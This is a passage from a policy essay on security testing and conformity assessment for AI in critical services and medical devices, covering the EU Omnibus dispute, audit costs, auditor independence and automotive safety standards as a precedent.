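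These figures come from a published benchmark of an old model, so they illustrate the grading method but are weak evidence about current products. Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply the whole procedure to examples from the privacy and bias categories, but not to any from security. They also keep most of their grading thresholds private, which would make it hard for a second auditor to check a grade.

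*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) examines what operators of power, water, transport and other critical services need. The team, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, screened 250 publications and reports on AI security and kept 226. Of these, 157 covered new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, 65 covered ways of compromising data, models and suppliers, and only 23 covered failures that spread from one system to another. A source could count in more than one category, and the counts reflect how much has been written about each problem, not how often it occurs.

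The review found that many defences assume conditions operators don't have. A defence may need full access to the model, frequent retraining or a system that testers can interrupt, whereas a power network runs continuously and often depends on a supplier's closed model. Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a defence would be useful in practice:

- how quickly operators can contain a problem after it starts
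- whether they can understand the AI's output well enough to act on it
- whether the system withstands several kinds of attack in combination
- whether they can trace and replace components from suppliers
- whether they have a workable plan for responding to incidents

Under the first criterion, the meaning of a test can depend on the sector. Suppose a detector notices a manipulated forecast in one second, but engineers need ten minutes to confirm the alarm and another twenty to get permission to switch to manual control. An assessor who tested only the model in a laboratory would measure a delay of one second, although the network would remain exposed for half an hour. Thapa and colleagues describe their criteria as analytical requirements, not as a complete compliance framework, so the criteria can inform sector assessments but don't settle who should carry them out.

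### From an AI developer to a hospital or railway

Proposals for auditing AI developers don't automatically apply to the organisations that use their models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Neither the hospital's X-ray classifier nor a narrow model that detects obstacles on a railway line fits that definition. Stealing a leading developer's model could be worth billions to a rival state, while an attacker at the hospital may only want to delay one patient's diagnosis.

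The hospital's drafting model is a closer fit if its vendor builds on a frontier model. An audit could then provide evidence about how the developer protects the model and its training data, which the vendor could not easily obtain itself. It would not show what happens when the finished product processes a malicious referral letter, or whether the radiologist notices an omission. Similarly, somebody would have to test a railway's camera, braking system and driver's response together. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive areas such as health. That could help the hospital as long as it also tested its own system.

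### The dispute over the EU Omnibus

The same disagreement had practical consequences in the Digital Omnibus negotiations. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to treat medical devices, machinery and several other products the same way as cars, which the AI Act covers only through later changes to sector law.

Industry groups supported the change. CECIMO, whose members make machine tools and would have to meet the additional requirements, complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). Bitkom, an association of German digital companies, backed the move for medical devices in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) as a way to avoid duplicate rules. DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's association, insisted in its *Q&A* (2026) that it wanted a single procedure, not deregulation. Members of all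 three groups would save money if the procedure became simpler.

BSI (2026) opposed the change. It sells testing and certification and runs a notified body for medical devices, so it benefits when the law requires outside assessment. BSI argued that the change would reduce the role of notified bodies and lead to different rules in different sectors. It also asked for a simpler procedure, in which a notified body that had already proved its independence for medical devices would only have to show that it had the extra skills for AI. BSI and the device makers therefore agreed that existing notified bodies should do the assessments, and disagreed mainly about which law should set the requirements.

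One of BSI's objections was that the Commission's draft would stop notified bodies from reviewing or testing the datasets behind AI in medical devices. BSI was worried about bias and gaps in the data, but an assessor who can't examine training data is also less likely to find poisoned images.

Two other groups with ties to the certification business opposed the change, according to DIGITALEUROPE, which disagreed with them. TÜV AI.Lab had found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 sector laws concerned, and the TIC Council warned of a regulatory gap lasting five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE replied that TÜV AI.Lab's finding described the laws before the change, and that the Commission could quickly add the missing requirements through secondary legislation. It also pointed out that certifiers earn more when assessments are compulsory.

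But commercial interest can't explain all the opposition. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful obligations. European associations of doctors and hospitals, which sell neither devices nor certificates, also signed an open letter against the change. Olbrechts conceded that neither set of rules might clearly apply during a transition. He wanted the Commission to write specific AI requirements into the device rules quickly, with fixed dates.

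Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise didn't exempt medical devices. MedTech Europe said it would continue its campaign in the separate revision of the medical device rules. The German Medical Association (2026) has since pointed out that the Commission's proposal for that revision would exempt AI devices from most provisions of the AI Act.

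### Cost and duplicated paperwork

CECIMO's statement cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €319,000 to bring a high-risk AI system into compliance, and then up to €150,000 a year. The initial cost and five years of annual costs could total about €1.07 million. A vendor with 200 hospital customers could recover this by charging each about €5,300, but a vendor with ten would have to charge each about €107,000. High fixed costs could therefore drive small vendors out of the market and leave more hospitals dependent on the same few models, which would increase the damage from a single successful attack.

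But these estimates cover all the requirements for high-risk AI, including documentation and quality management, so they don't show what attack tests cost. They are also upper limits, quoted by companies that want lower costs. A fair comparison would need the price of a specific set of attack tests and an estimate of the harm they prevent. That harm would be hard to estimate without knowing how often people attack the system.

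The complaint about paperwork is more persuasive. DIGITALEUROPE notes that the AI Act and the device rules use different concepts of risk. Both also require risk management and quality management, so a vendor may have to describe the same work twice. But DIGITALEUROPE overstates the duplication when it claims that a manufacturer has to go through two assessments that "cannot be merged into one". Later in the same document, it acknowledges that the AI Act makes its requirements part of the device assessment and lets one qualified notified body cover both.

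Attack tests would seldom duplicate existing tests, because the device rules don't explicitly require them. Olbrechts argues that a separate AI procedure would add no meaningful safety check for software that looks for cancer in tissue samples, because its maker already has to prove that it works clinically. That may be true of a second accuracy test, but a clinical trial on ordinary samples would not reveal a backdoor. Combining the procedures would avoid duplicate paperwork while keeping the attack tests, since the vendor could send both sets of results to one assessor in one file.

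### Finding qualified and independent assessors

Specialists who can design a good attack test are scarce. DIGITALEUROPE reports that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to apply for designation under the AI Act. If AI work were spread evenly across all 44 and then shifted to those 20, each would have 2.2 times as much. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), from the German device makers' association, counts 51 notified bodies, so the share that planned to apply may be even smaller. Both associations wanted relief from the rules, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also reports that the Commission's consultations identified delays in designating assessment bodies as a critical bottleneck.

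A separate class of assessors could use existing specialists more efficiently, though it would not create more of them. One expert team could serve medicine, railways and power networks, instead of each sector trying to hire its own. But the team would need a great deal of help from people who know each sector. For example, a tester with only general-purpose attacks could have approved the ultrasound model that Dietrich and McShannon fooled.

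A notified body could solve part of this problem by hiring an outside team to run the attack tests and judging the results itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. The hospital's vendor would still deal with one assessor and receive one certificate. The notified body would need at least one person who could tell a serious attack test from a weak one.

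Independence is a separate issue from specialisation. A notified body is already independent of the device's maker, while a specialist AI auditor may depend on the company that pays it. A vendor that can choose its auditor may prefer the one that makes the fewest attack attempts. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, keeping audits separate from paid advice, and letting governments make spot checks. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. These safeguards would be useful whether the assessor worked only on AI or on the whole device.

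The case for an outside assessor is stronger where none exists. AI for power networks, for example, is self-assessed, so adding a specialist would provide a second opinion. The hospital's vendor already gets one from a notified body, provided that body has the necessary skills.

### Models that change faster than certificates

Frequent updates are a problem for any assessor, but especially for one whose approval is required in addition to another's. Suppose the hospital's vendor retrains its classifier every month and a separate security assessment takes three months. By the time the vendor receives the certificate, it has trained three newer versions. It must either hold them back, including any that fix a security flaw, or release versions that nobody outside the company has assessed.

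Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Automated checks would cover the parts that change often. Auditors would return after major releases or incidents, and would review what changes more slowly, such as management, at longer intervals. For the hospital, the vendor could run an agreed set of attack tests on every version and send the results to the notified body, which would rerun some of the tests itself.

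Gekker and colleagues likewise favour continuous checks alongside periodic audits, and point to nuclear power as a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site. Stationing inspectors at every vendor of X-ray software would be far too expensive, but it might be affordable for a developer whose model thousands of hospitals use.

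An agreed set of tests also goes out of date, and a vendor may learn to pass it without becoming more secure, so someone has to keep adding new attacks. A shared specialist centre would have an advantage in doing this because it could see a new attack in one sector and warn the others.

### The precedent of vehicle engineering

Carmakers already treat accidental failures and attacks as separate but connected problems. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against danger from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Each standard has its own method for deciding which dangers need the most work.

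Under ISO 26262, engineers consider how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they consider the damage an attack could cause and how feasible it is, including the time, expertise and equipment it would take. The difference matters because an attacker can choose the situation. A particular pattern of stickers would almost never appear on a stop sign by chance, so engineers might dismiss it in an analysis based on ordinary driving, whereas in a security analysis they would consider how hard the stickers are to print.

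The standards link the two teams' work. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity staff. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its ratings for physical injury from ISO 26262, so both teams judge the severity of a crash in the same way. The hospital's vendor could similarly analyze accidental errors and deliberate attacks separately, but rate harm to patients on the same scale in both analyses.

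Vehicle law requires a separate cybersecurity certificate, but the authorities that approve vehicles also handle it. This precedent therefore supports using separate methods and specialist staff within an existing approval system more than creating a new authority for AI.

DIGITALEUROPE cited cars as evidence that AI requirements can work through sector law, but nobody can judge whether they do until the EU has adopted those requirements. The example also doesn't prove that this arrangement protects trained models.

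Linked teams also have to settle conflicts between safety and security. Suppose the hospital's classifier shuts down after ten suspicious images to stop an attacker from practising on it. The security team would count that as a success, but an attacker could trigger the shutdown deliberately, and a faulty scanner could trigger it by accident. Urgent X-rays would then no longer be moved to the top of the list. Both teams would have to agree in advance on a fallback, such as having a radiologist read every new image until the classifier works again.
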